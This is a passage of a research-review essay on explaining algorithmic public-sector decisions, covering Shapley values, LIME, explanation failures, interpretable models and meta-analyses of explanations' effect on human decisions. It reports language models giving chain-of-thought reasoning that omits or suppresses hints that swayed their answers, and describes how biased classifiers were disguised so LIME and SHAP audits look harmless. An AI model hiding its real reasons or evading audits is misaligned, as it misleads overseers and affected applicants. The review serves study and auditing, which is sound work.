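A household might score 0.70, made up of the average score of 0.03 plus 0.40 for irregular income, 0.22 for a recent move and 0.05 for a shared address. The city will investigate this household if the city holds either of the first two views in the table, but not if it holds the third. The attribution is the same in all three cases because the threshold is not part of the score. A counterfactual explanation would change with the threshold, but it would not give the reason for setting the threshold at 0.5, which is what the 45 innocent households in the middle row would most want to know.

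The city also has to choose what to do about a high fraud score. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a prediction is sometimes all a policymaker needs, as when someone decides whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it does not affect the rain, and the right response to rain is obvious. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no policy problem in which the best intervention was clear from a prediction alone. The city might respond to a high score by sending an investigator, phoning to check the figures or offering help with the form. The best choice depends on the original dispute over whether the problem is dishonesty or a bad form.

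Written rules involve value judgements too, but they can leave the ultimate aim open. Brookings gives Coyle's example of how people can disagree about whether justice is for retribution or rehabilitation and still agree on sentencing guidelines. A learning algorithm needs a precisely specified objective, so its developers have to settle what politicians left vague. Coyle concludes that making models more explainable will never resolve this.

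The algorithm that produced British school grades during the pandemic gave most weight to matching each school's past distribution of grades, because the government wanted to prevent grade inflation. Strong pupils at schools with poor past results lost marks, while small classes, which were common at private schools, escaped the adjustment. Coyle thinks statisticians might have warned of these consequences if the government had stated its aim publicly beforehand, so openness about the aim would have been useful, probably more so than explaining each pupil's grade. But openness would not have removed the conflict between keeping every school's results stable and treating every pupil fairly.

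In their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimisation is presumptively illegitimate and that developers should have to show why a particular system is not harmful. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they make the milder claim that the approach fails on its own terms. Their case is strongest against the claim that optimising for accuracy avoids politics. It gives weaker support for a conclusion about predictive optimisation in general, because they examined eight particularly consequential systems in detail and had only partial or circumstantial evidence for some of the flaws.

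### Are people any easier to explain?

Some defenders of algorithmic decisions reply that human decisions are opaque too. Nobody can inspect the brain of an official who refuses a benefit. People are often wrong about their own motives, and a judge may settle on a fair outcome first and then look for a precedent. Yet we accept a brief statement of reasons from people, while some critics demand to see the inner workings of a machine. In 2018 a House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could generate a full and satisfactory explanation. The defenders see this as a double standard that could keep good systems out of areas where human judgement is poor.

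The reply works well against the demand for a complete technical description, and it also exposes a flaw in the argument from ambiguity. If nobody could explain a decision about an ambiguous problem, ministers, judges and caseworkers could not explain their decisions on immigration or welfare either. Critics of algorithms can also acknowledge the flaws in human judgement. Wang and colleagues describe it as noisy, costly and biased, with goals that are less explicit than those of bureaucratic rules.

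But the reply doesn't deal with justification. An official who writes "you did not report your second job" gives a reason for the decision. The claimant can answer that there was no second job, or that the law exempts such earnings, and the official then has to give way or find a better reason. This exchange can work even if the written reason poorly describes what happened in the official's head. "Irregular income added 0.40" describes a calculation, and the claimant can't rebut it in the same way, because it may be true and still be no reason to suspect this household. Holding people and machines to the same standard would require someone at the city to give a proper reason for the investigation and defend it.

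Instead of a learned model or human intuition, the city could use a written rule, whose conditions councillors can debate before it affects anyone. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that on a range of tasks, well-designed formulas that people can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning. People would still have to decide what counts as fraud and how many false accusations are acceptable, but a formula makes it easier for them to see what they are arguing about. A learned model does have one advantage over caseworkers, who may each apply a different threshold without realising it. The model applies the same threshold to everyone, and the city can publish that threshold and the council can vote on it.

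## Whether explanations describe the model accurately

In the invented permit case, the official read that income had added 0.30 to the refusal score. A separate program calculates such numbers afterwards, because a learned model does not contain them, and someone must first decide what "added" means.

The best-known definition comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a group's earnings among members who had contributed different amounts. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the idea to machine learning under the name SHAP. In SHAP, the members are the model's inputs, and the earnings are the difference between this applicant's score and the average score.

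### Shapley values and LIME

Suppose the model has only two inputs, income and length of stay. The average refusal score is 0.35 and this applicant scores 0.75, which leaves a difference of 0.40 to divide between the two inputs. Someone who knew only the applicant's income would expect a score of 0.55, and someone who knew only the length of stay would expect 0.45.

The Shapley calculation starts from the average and reveals the inputs one at a time. If income comes first, it adds 0.20, and length of stay then adds the remaining 0.20. If length of stay comes first, it adds 0.10 and income adds 0.30. Neither order is the right one, so an input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders. Income gets 0.25 and length of stay gets 0.15, which add up to 0.40.

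With *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that excludes *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the score to expect from the inputs in *S* alone, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. The last bracket is therefore the change that *i* brings. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. A model with 60 inputs has more than 10¹⁷ such sets for each input, so software has to estimate the values.

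Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given *v*, SHAP is the only additive attribution with three desirable properties. The attributions add up to the score, a missing input gets zero, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input matters more. But there is more than one way to define *v*, the model's output when some inputs are unknown, so the proof does not establish a single correct explanation.

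*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which relies on the fact that a curved surface looks flat from close up. LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs for altered versions of the applicant's data, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original and penalising the use of many inputs. The user has to choose how quickly the weight falls with distance from the original, and no setting is obviously right. Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular weighting makes this procedure compute Shapley values. LIME's own settings don't produce Shapley values, so its contributions may not add up to the score.

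### An input that the model ignores

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider a model with two inputs that returns the first one, *x*1. This input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and *x*2 always equals *x*1. When *x*1 is 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above average. The definition of *v* matters because it determines how much of that 0.5 is attributed to *x*2.

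The model cannot run with an input missing, so the program fills the gap with values from other cases and averages the outputs. Marginal averaging takes these values from all cases, while conditional averaging takes them only from cases that match the known inputs.

| Inputs known | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only *x*1 | 1 | 1 |
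| Only *x*2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit to *x*1** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Credit to *x*2** | **0** | **0.25** |

The versions differ only in the third row. With marginal averaging, knowing *x*2 doesn't change the expected output, because the program still fills in *x*1 with 0 half the time. With conditional averaging, every case that matches *x*2 = 1 also has *x*1 = 1, so the expected output rises to 1. Whichever input comes first then gets the whole 0.5, so each input averages 0.25 over the two orders.

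The contributions add up in both versions, but the two versions lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model used *x*2. Suppose that *x*1 is the language of the application form and *x*2 is nationality, and that the two always coincide in this service's files. A programmer looking for a fault wants to know that the model never uses nationality. A lawyer who suspects discrimination may learn more from the conditional version, since a rule based on the form's language refuses exactly the same people as one based on nationality. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the indirect influence debate.

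Janzing and colleagues favour marginal averaging. They argue that the inputs cause the output, so the right test is to set one input and leave the others unchanged. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages but used marginal ones as an approximation, because conditional averages are hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with marginal averages.

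Marginal averaging runs the model on impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) discusses this problem and mainly uses conditional averages. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends marginal averaging for explaining a model and conditional averaging for exploring relationships in the data. That seems sensible, but an official who sees "nationality: 0.00" on a screen can't tell which kind of averaging produced it. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), many other methods run into the same difficulty whenever inputs are correlated.

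### What an attribution does not reveal

Even someone who knows which version produced the figures can easily misinterpret them. For example, if income has a positive attribution in a loan model, one can't safely infer that more income would raise the score further. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

For example, suppose a model calculates an approval score from income alone, and the score rises with income up to €3,000 a month and slowly falls after that. Because income is the only input, its attribution is the applicant's score minus the average score. An applicant on €3,500 may still score above average, so income gets a positive attribution, although earning more would lower the score.

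The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness means that the contributions sum to the difference from the average. Linearity means that if the model just adds up separate functions of each input, the attribution of an input depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. Suppose a user tries to work out from the attribution whether the score rises or falls with income near this applicant. Let the specificity be the user's lowest chance of being right across all the models in which it rises, and the sensitivity the lowest chance across those in which it falls. If the class of possible models is flexible enough, then

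specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The user cannot do better than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for both. The proof keeps the model fixed near the applicant and changes it far away. The distant changes shift the average, and with it the attribution, which can take any value while the model's behaviour near the applicant stays the same.

This is a worst-case result, and real models aren't designed to produce the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. In a family of very simple curves, the attribution had the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and compared the attributions with the effect of varying each input directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both in predicting which direction of change would raise the output and in predicting whether the model was sensitive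 to an input. LIME and two methods based on the model's slope at a point sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

A simple remedy is to test the model directly. A service that wants to know whether a higher income would help an applicant can change the income, run the model again and see whether the score improves. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeating such queries once someone has specified the question. The result is close to a counterfactual explanation and does not depend on how the model treats distant cases. It is also harder to misread than a list of contributions.

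### Methods that disagree

If attributions depend on hidden choices, methods that make different choices should often disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work, and 21 had often run into disagreements. They minded when two methods picked out different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

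Krishna and colleagues then measured agreement among six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a set of records from an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Agreement was much worse for a model that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two methods that score single pixels had a correlation of only 0.001. Disagreement generally grew with the number of inputs and may also grow with the model's complexity.

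Two explanations can disagree without either being false, as the example with the copied input shows, but users have no good way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to researchers and engineers. In 86 percent of their responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or did not know what to do. An agency could also run several methods and publish the explanation that makes its model look best.

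In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), researchers trained models so that different explanation methods would agree more about them. This spares users from choosing between conflicting explanations, but explanations that agree can still be misleading.

### Explanations that do not depend on the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced tests that don't require agreement about the right explanation. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly influenced an image classifier's output. If the map describes what the model learned, erasing what the model learned should change the map.

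In one test, the researchers replace the model's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and redraw the map after each step. In the other, they shuffle the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a bird may be labelled "truck", and train a new model to memorise the shuffled labels. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed when the parameters became random. Integrated Gradients was in between. The signs of its values were scrambled almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the shape of the bird.

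People had trusted these maps partly because they looked right. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using any model, produces strikingly similar pictures. A map that outlines the bird may therefore show what is in the photograph and nothing about the classifier.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a criticism of these tests by Yona and colleagues, who argue that the results depend on the images used. Guided Backpropagation passes their version, which combines several objects or parts of objects in one picture. A method that fails the original test may therefore still suit some purposes. Passing is also weak evidence that a method is accurate, because a map can change with the model and still describe it badly.

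### Explanations that hide a biased model

The failures described so far are accidental, but an organisation may also want its explanations to mislead. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that classified real people by race alone, or by gender alone for loans, and disguised them so that the explanations looked harmless. The disguise exploits the artificial cases that both methods rely on.

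| Dataset | LIME deceived | SHAP deceived |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% |

The table gives the share of test cases in which the simplest version of the attack moved race or gender out of first place in the explanation. The models disguised against LIME made exactly the same decisions as the openly biased ones, while those disguised against SHAP made the same decision in 75 to 91 percent of cases.

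The attack matters most to auditors, who may have to examine a model that its owner wants approved. It defeats an audit that relies on LIME or SHAP alone, but an auditor who compared outcomes for real people of different races would have caught these models, because their decisions remained as biased as before. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a technical defence against the attack.

### What recent work has repaired

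Much of the progress since then consists of making the hidden choices visible. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many of these failures to five choices, including what it means for an input to be absent and which baseline to compare the case with. It concludes that no method is free of assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. In the copied-input example, following the checklist would mean stating whether the averages were marginal or conditional, so that readers would know what the 0 or the 0.25 measures. These disclosures will not help an applicant, though, unless the agency explains them in a sentence the applicant can understand.

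Another fix is to attribute the result to groups of inputs instead of to each input separately. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that when inputs are correlated, ordinary attributions cannot represent even some very simple models, but group attributions can. In the permit example, a joint score of 0.5 for language and nationality would be correct under either definition, though someone still has to choose the groups.

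*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) values an explanation by how much it could improve a decision, regardless of how accurately it describes the model. The paper proves that an ideal decision-maker who already has the case data and the model's output gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, because it contains no new information. This decision-maker also knows how data, outputs and outcomes are related. No official does, so an explanation may still help a real person notice something in the file, but it cannot add a fact that the file lacks. In an example with chest X-rays, showing a similar earlier patient gave more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP did, and every explanation gave much less than the full data.

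### Using a readable model instead

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against trying to repair these methods. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original, so any explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 percent of cases, and users do not know which cases those are.

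Rudin adds that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still misdescribe how it gets them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. A simple imitation that uses race might make the same predictions. It would then give "because they are black" as the reason, although the model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in its analysis of COMPAS. This is the reverse of the error that Slack and colleagues engineered, because here the explanation attributes the use of race to a model that may not use it.

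Rudin's alternative is to use interpretable models from the start. The standard objection is that they are less accurate, which Rudin calls a myth for structured data with meaningful variables, such as age or income. The main example is a rule list that an algorithm learned from Florida court records:

- Predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20.
- Predict an arrest for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences.
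- Predict an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list is about as accurate on the Florida data as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Readers can also see predictions they might object to, such as that every 19-year-old man will be arrested. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, Rudin found that algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. Readable results helped the team correct faulty data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

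A description can be incomplete without being false, so the argument that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations meant to replace the model. "Raising this applicant's income by €200 would reverse the result" leaves out nearly everything about the model but may be exactly true. The COMPAS comparison is good evidence that the secrecy and the 130 factors add little accuracy, but it does not compare simple rules with deep learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it.

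Lundberg and Lee take the opposing view that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets. This is most convincing for images and text, where a single pixel or word means little alone, so a short rule about one pixel's brightness can't find a tumour. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) makes progress on this with an image classifier whose design lets people see how each patch of a picture contributes. Its maps of these contributions do change when the researchers randomise the parameters.

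Knowing which patch mattered explains much less than a rule list does. Rudin makes the same criticism of saliency maps, which show which parts of an image the network used but not how it used them. In Rudin's example, a picture of a dog, the map supporting "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one supporting "transverse flute".

Rudin has the stronger argument for permits and benefits, where the inputs are mostly things like income and household size. An agency that wants a black box for such data should at least have to show that an interpretable model does worse. Rudin proposes two rules along these lines. The stricter would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder would require a black box's developers to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Neither rule would help much with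 software that processes applicants' letters, because nobody has a short rule list that can interpret prose.

### Reasons that a language model writes

Language models can process letters and generate explanations of their recommendations in ordinary prose. But a model generates the explanation word by word, as it does the recommendation, and the explanation may omit factors that influenced the recommendation.

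Reasoning models may give more accurate explanations. They write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so the steps can influence the answer. Their influence seems to vary by task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a test in which researchers insert errors into the reasoning and see whether what follows changes. It finds that the difficulty of the task affects how much the reasoning matters.

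Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's answer, so researchers often put a hint in the question, find the cases where it changes the answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early example in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions cut accuracy by up to 36 percent. The written reasoning never mentioned the order and instead gave arguments for whichever answer the model produced.

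*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) showed that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. The researchers looked for contradictory answers. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of the answers must be wrong, and a pattern of such pairs suggests that something other than the stated arguments determines the answers. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones but were not entirely faithful.

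The broadest figures come from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which tested 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions from standard examinations in many subjects. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, making 41,832 runs in total. The hints included a user's supposed opinion, information hidden in metadata and clues about how the grading worked. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29 percent of those with a hint.

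| Where Young looked | Share that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|
| Most faithful model (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) | 89.9% |
| Least faithful model (Seed-1.6-Flash) | 39.7% |
| Hints based on a user's opinion, all models | 53.9% |
| Hints based on consistency, all models | 35.5% |
| Reasoning text, by keyword search | about 87.5% |
| Final answer, by keyword search | about 28.6% |

A model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did, so larger models will not necessarily solve the problem. The last two rows matter most for a public agency, because an applicant will probably receive the final answer without the pages of reasoning behind it, and the answer usually omitted the hint even when the reasoning mentioned it. Young concludes that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it, which is a strong claim to base on a keyword search, since a short answer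 has less room to mention anything. Still, the gap between the reasoning and the answers is so large that an agency using such a model should at least keep the reasoning on file.

These percentages depend on how faithfulness is scored. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found 74.4 percent faithful, and a keyword search backed by a panel of language models found 82.6 percent. A stricter judge, which accepted a mention only if the hint played a real part in the reasoning, found 69.7 percent. For one model, the results from the panel method and the stricter judge differed by 30.6 percentage points. Comparing figures from different studies is therefore risky, and a rise from one year to the next may reflect more lenient scoring.

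Hint tests are also easier than real cases because the researchers know which influence they are looking for. A permit file may contain dozens of influences, and a model that mentions one may leave out the rest. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tries to address this problem by changing ordinary prompts and checking whether the answer changes. It found many cases where the reasoning left out important parts of the decision without stating anything false.

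An agency could run a similar check itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks a model to edit a text so that its answer would reverse, then runs the model on the edited text. If the answer stays the same, the explanation was wrong. This is the same remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose. It works on a model of any complexity, but it can verify only the one change that the model proposed.

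An official apparently cannot treat unfaithful reasoning as a warning that the answer is wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds that less faithful answers tend to go with greater uncertainty in the model, but that overall faithfulness had no consistent link with correctness. One component of the faithfulness measure did separate right from wrong answers for one model, but much less clearly for others.

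### Looking inside the network

Instead of trusting the text, researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the network's internal activity. They try to find out which internal signals represent what, and how one leads to the next. If they succeeded completely, they could produce something like MYCIN's trace for a learned model.

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which collects the company's research on the subject, acknowledges that "nobody really knows" how modern language models work internally. It also lists partial successes, including evidence from October 2025 that models can to some extent report on their own internal states. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses internal activity to detect unfaithful reasoning. The researchers track how meaning develops through the network's layers as the model writes, and find that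 faithful and unfaithful reasoning differ across the whole path rather than at any single layer. A detector like this might flag a suspicious explanation but be unable to supply the true one.

Interpretability tools do not always beat simpler methods. *Would this change your answer?* found that they did not improve explanations of the behaviour of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether or not it reasoned before answering. Such results have led some researchers to lower their aims. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how his team turned to tasks on current models where it can test whether a method works. Even a method that passes these tests is mainly useful to a developer with full access to the model, and a government that rents a language model from a company usually lacks that access.

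## The average effect of explanations on decisions

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still make no difference to what people decide. Researchers test this by giving people the same cases with different kinds of help and counting the correct decisions. A full test needs three groups: people who decide alone, people who also see an AI's recommendation, and people who see the recommendation with an explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the last two groups, because comparing the third group with the first also counts the benefit of the recommendation.

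*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) included all three groups. Participants used census data to predict people's incomes, or COMPAS records to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The explanations were short rules stating which facts were enough to produce the AI's prediction. The table shows the average percentage of correct decisions, as listed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022).

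| Task | Alone | With AI | With AI and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 64.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Reoffending | 63.7 | 63.9 | 60.0 |

On the income task, people given a recommendation and an explanation scored 9 points higher than people without help, but the recommendation alone accounts for 6 of those points. On the reoffending task, people did worse with the explanation than without it. Each group had only about 50 people, too few to settle much with one experiment. A meta-analysis combines the results of many such experiments.

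### Measuring the effect

Some tasks are harder than others, and some groups of participants vary more. A meta-analysis therefore converts each result to a common scale, usually the standardised mean difference:

(average accuracy with explanation − average accuracy without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individuals in a group typically are from the group's average. The meta-analyses below report effects as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, corrected for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects.

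If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 raises accuracy by 0.9 points, or about one more correct decision in 110. An effect of 0.52 raises it by 5.2 points, or about one more in 19. Ten points is realistic because the standard deviations ranged from about 5 to 12 points in the studies that Schemmer and colleagues used to compare explained with unexplained advice, and the standard deviation was just under 10 in the Dutch immigration experiment.

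If scores follow a bell curve and we draw one person at random from each group, the person with the explanation will do better about 52.5 percent of the time when the effect is 0.09, and about 64 percent of the time when it is 0.52.

### Twenty-seven articles combined

In a 2026 meta-analysis, Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study asked people to choose from set answers, one of which was correct, and gave different people different kinds of help. Haag excluded experiments that only asked participants to predict the model's output, because people can do this well and still make bad decisions.

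AI advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 compared with no help, based on 4,589 participants. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from 0.28 to 0.76. Compared with AI advice alone, the improvement was 0.09, based on 7,706 participants, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. Nearly all of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanation.

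In the Dutch experiment, participants with readable rules outperformed those with the unexplained recommendation by about 0.40 on the same measure, more than four times Haag's average. The size of this difference is another reason to suspect that something besides readability helped the participants with the rules.

The results varied more than chance would explain. I², the estimated share of the variation between results that does not come from sampling error, was 86 percent in the comparison with no help and 50 percent in the comparison with AI advice alone. Removing 5 of the 68 results from the second comparison cut I² to 15 percent and left the average effect almost unchanged at 0.10.

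Haag concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the setting. But the figures could also mean that explanations have a similar small effect nearly everywhere, and that a few unusual conditions cause most of the variation. Removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, so the data don't clearly support either interpretation.

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials. It covers, for example, how researchers assigned people to groups, whether they excluded participants afterwards and whether they reported results selectively. The riskier the studies, the more explanations seemed to add to AI advice:

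| Risk of bias | Effect of adding an explanation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Haag's article reports a p-value of 0.02 for the middle result, which would make it significant, but this is inconsistent with its interval, which includes zero. Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias, but without them the average effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

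The interval makes a large average gain from explanations very unlikely, at least on tasks like these, but it doesn't rule out a small one. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it runs from a tiny loss to a gain of 1.5 points. The benefit of explained advice over no help doesn't appear to come from weak studies, because the effect was larger in studies at low risk of bias (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37).

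No kind of explanation reliably beat the others. Compared with AI advice alone, feature attributions improved decisions by 0.11 and similar examples by 0.07, while counterfactual explanations worsened them slightly (−0.02). Only the effect of attributions differs significantly from zero, but a direct test found no significant difference between the three kinds, and the interval for counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21) includes the estimate for attributions. Most of the studies used post-hoc explanations, so they hardly test Rudin's proposal to use interpretable models instead.

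### How the estimate has changed

The estimate has barely changed as researchers have added studies. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) reported an earlier version of the analysis, and Schemmer and colleagues had pooled nine articles before that.

| Meta-analysis | Articles | Explained advice against no help | Explained advice against AI advice alone |
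|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

These three analyses share many of the same studies, so they are not independent confirmations. They also distinguish advice from explanation differently. Schemmer and colleagues count a confidence score as an explanation, whereas Haag counts it as part of ordinary AI advice.

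Schemmer and colleagues also give a prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new study might lie. For advice with explanations compared with advice alone, the interval runs from −0.59 to 0.74 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of users' accuracy is 10 points, adding explanations to a particular system might lower their accuracy by about 6 points or raise it by about 7. An agency that wants to know whether explanations help its own officials therefore has to test the explanations with those officials on its own cases.

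The same analysis is discouraging for decisions based on tabular data, such as those about permits and benefits. People who received advice with explanations did much better than people working alone when the data was text (an effect of 0.72), but hardly any better when it was tabular (0.01). However, the eight tabular results come from only two articles, and most are about predicting what defendants will do, which is hard for both people and models. That is a different kind of task from checking whether an applicant meets a legal condition.

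### A classic experiment

In the early studies, the AI was usually much better at the task than the participants. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time, the AI 87 percent, and people with the AI's help 75 percent. When the AI is this much better, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their scores, even if it doesn't help them recognize when the AI is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) removed this advantage by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

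The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In two, participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and in the third they answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose 50 reviews of each kind, and the AI classified 42 of each 50 correctly. Some participants worked alone, others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. In the simplest version of the explanation, LIME identified the words that contributed most to the recommendation, and the screen highlighted them in the review.

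Participants learned after each answer whether it was correct. They earned a bonus for high accuracy, but on the reviews the accuracy required was too high to reach by always following the AI.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89 percent, better than either alone. Those who also saw the highlighted words reached 88 percent. In the other two tasks too, the AI's advice helped, and explanations added no significant further benefit.

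On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. An explanation presents evidence for a wrong answer in the same way as for a right one. For example, if the AI wrongly calls a review positive, the explanation highlights the most positive words in it, and a reader may stop there and miss the complaint at the end.

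The effect of an explanation on accuracy depends partly on how often the AI is right. Suppose explanations lead people to accept 2 percentage points more of the correct recommendations and 10 points more of the wrong ones. With 42 correct and 8 wrong recommendations, people gain 0.84 correct decisions and lose 0.80, so the two effects nearly cancel out. In the Dutch experiment, where 15 of 30 recommendations were wrong, the same shift would gain 0.3 correct decisions and lose 1.5.

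Bansal and colleagues tried to fix this by highlighting the evidence for both answers, either every time or only when the AI's confidence was low. They also replaced LIME's highlights with passages that one of the researchers had picked by hand. None of this significantly improved overall accuracy. The failure of the hand-picked passages suggests that poor explanations from software were not the main problem.

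People nevertheless liked the hand-picked passages. On the beer reviews, 70 percent of people who saw them called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups were almost equally accurate, so a survey of users alone would have made the explanations look more effective than they were.

The book reviews were an exception. The simplest explanations made people about 5 percent more accurate on them when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were obvious. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reported that explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, without measurably changing how often they overrode wrong advice. Making explanations more convincing doesn't seem to help, since explanations that a language model wrote to be persuasive did not improve decisions in *Human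 Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026).

### When the person or the AI is better alone

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone.

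The outcome depended largely on who was better at the task. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One of the experiments shows both patterns:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

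Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, an official's knowledge of immigration law may matter more for catching errors than the AI's explanation.

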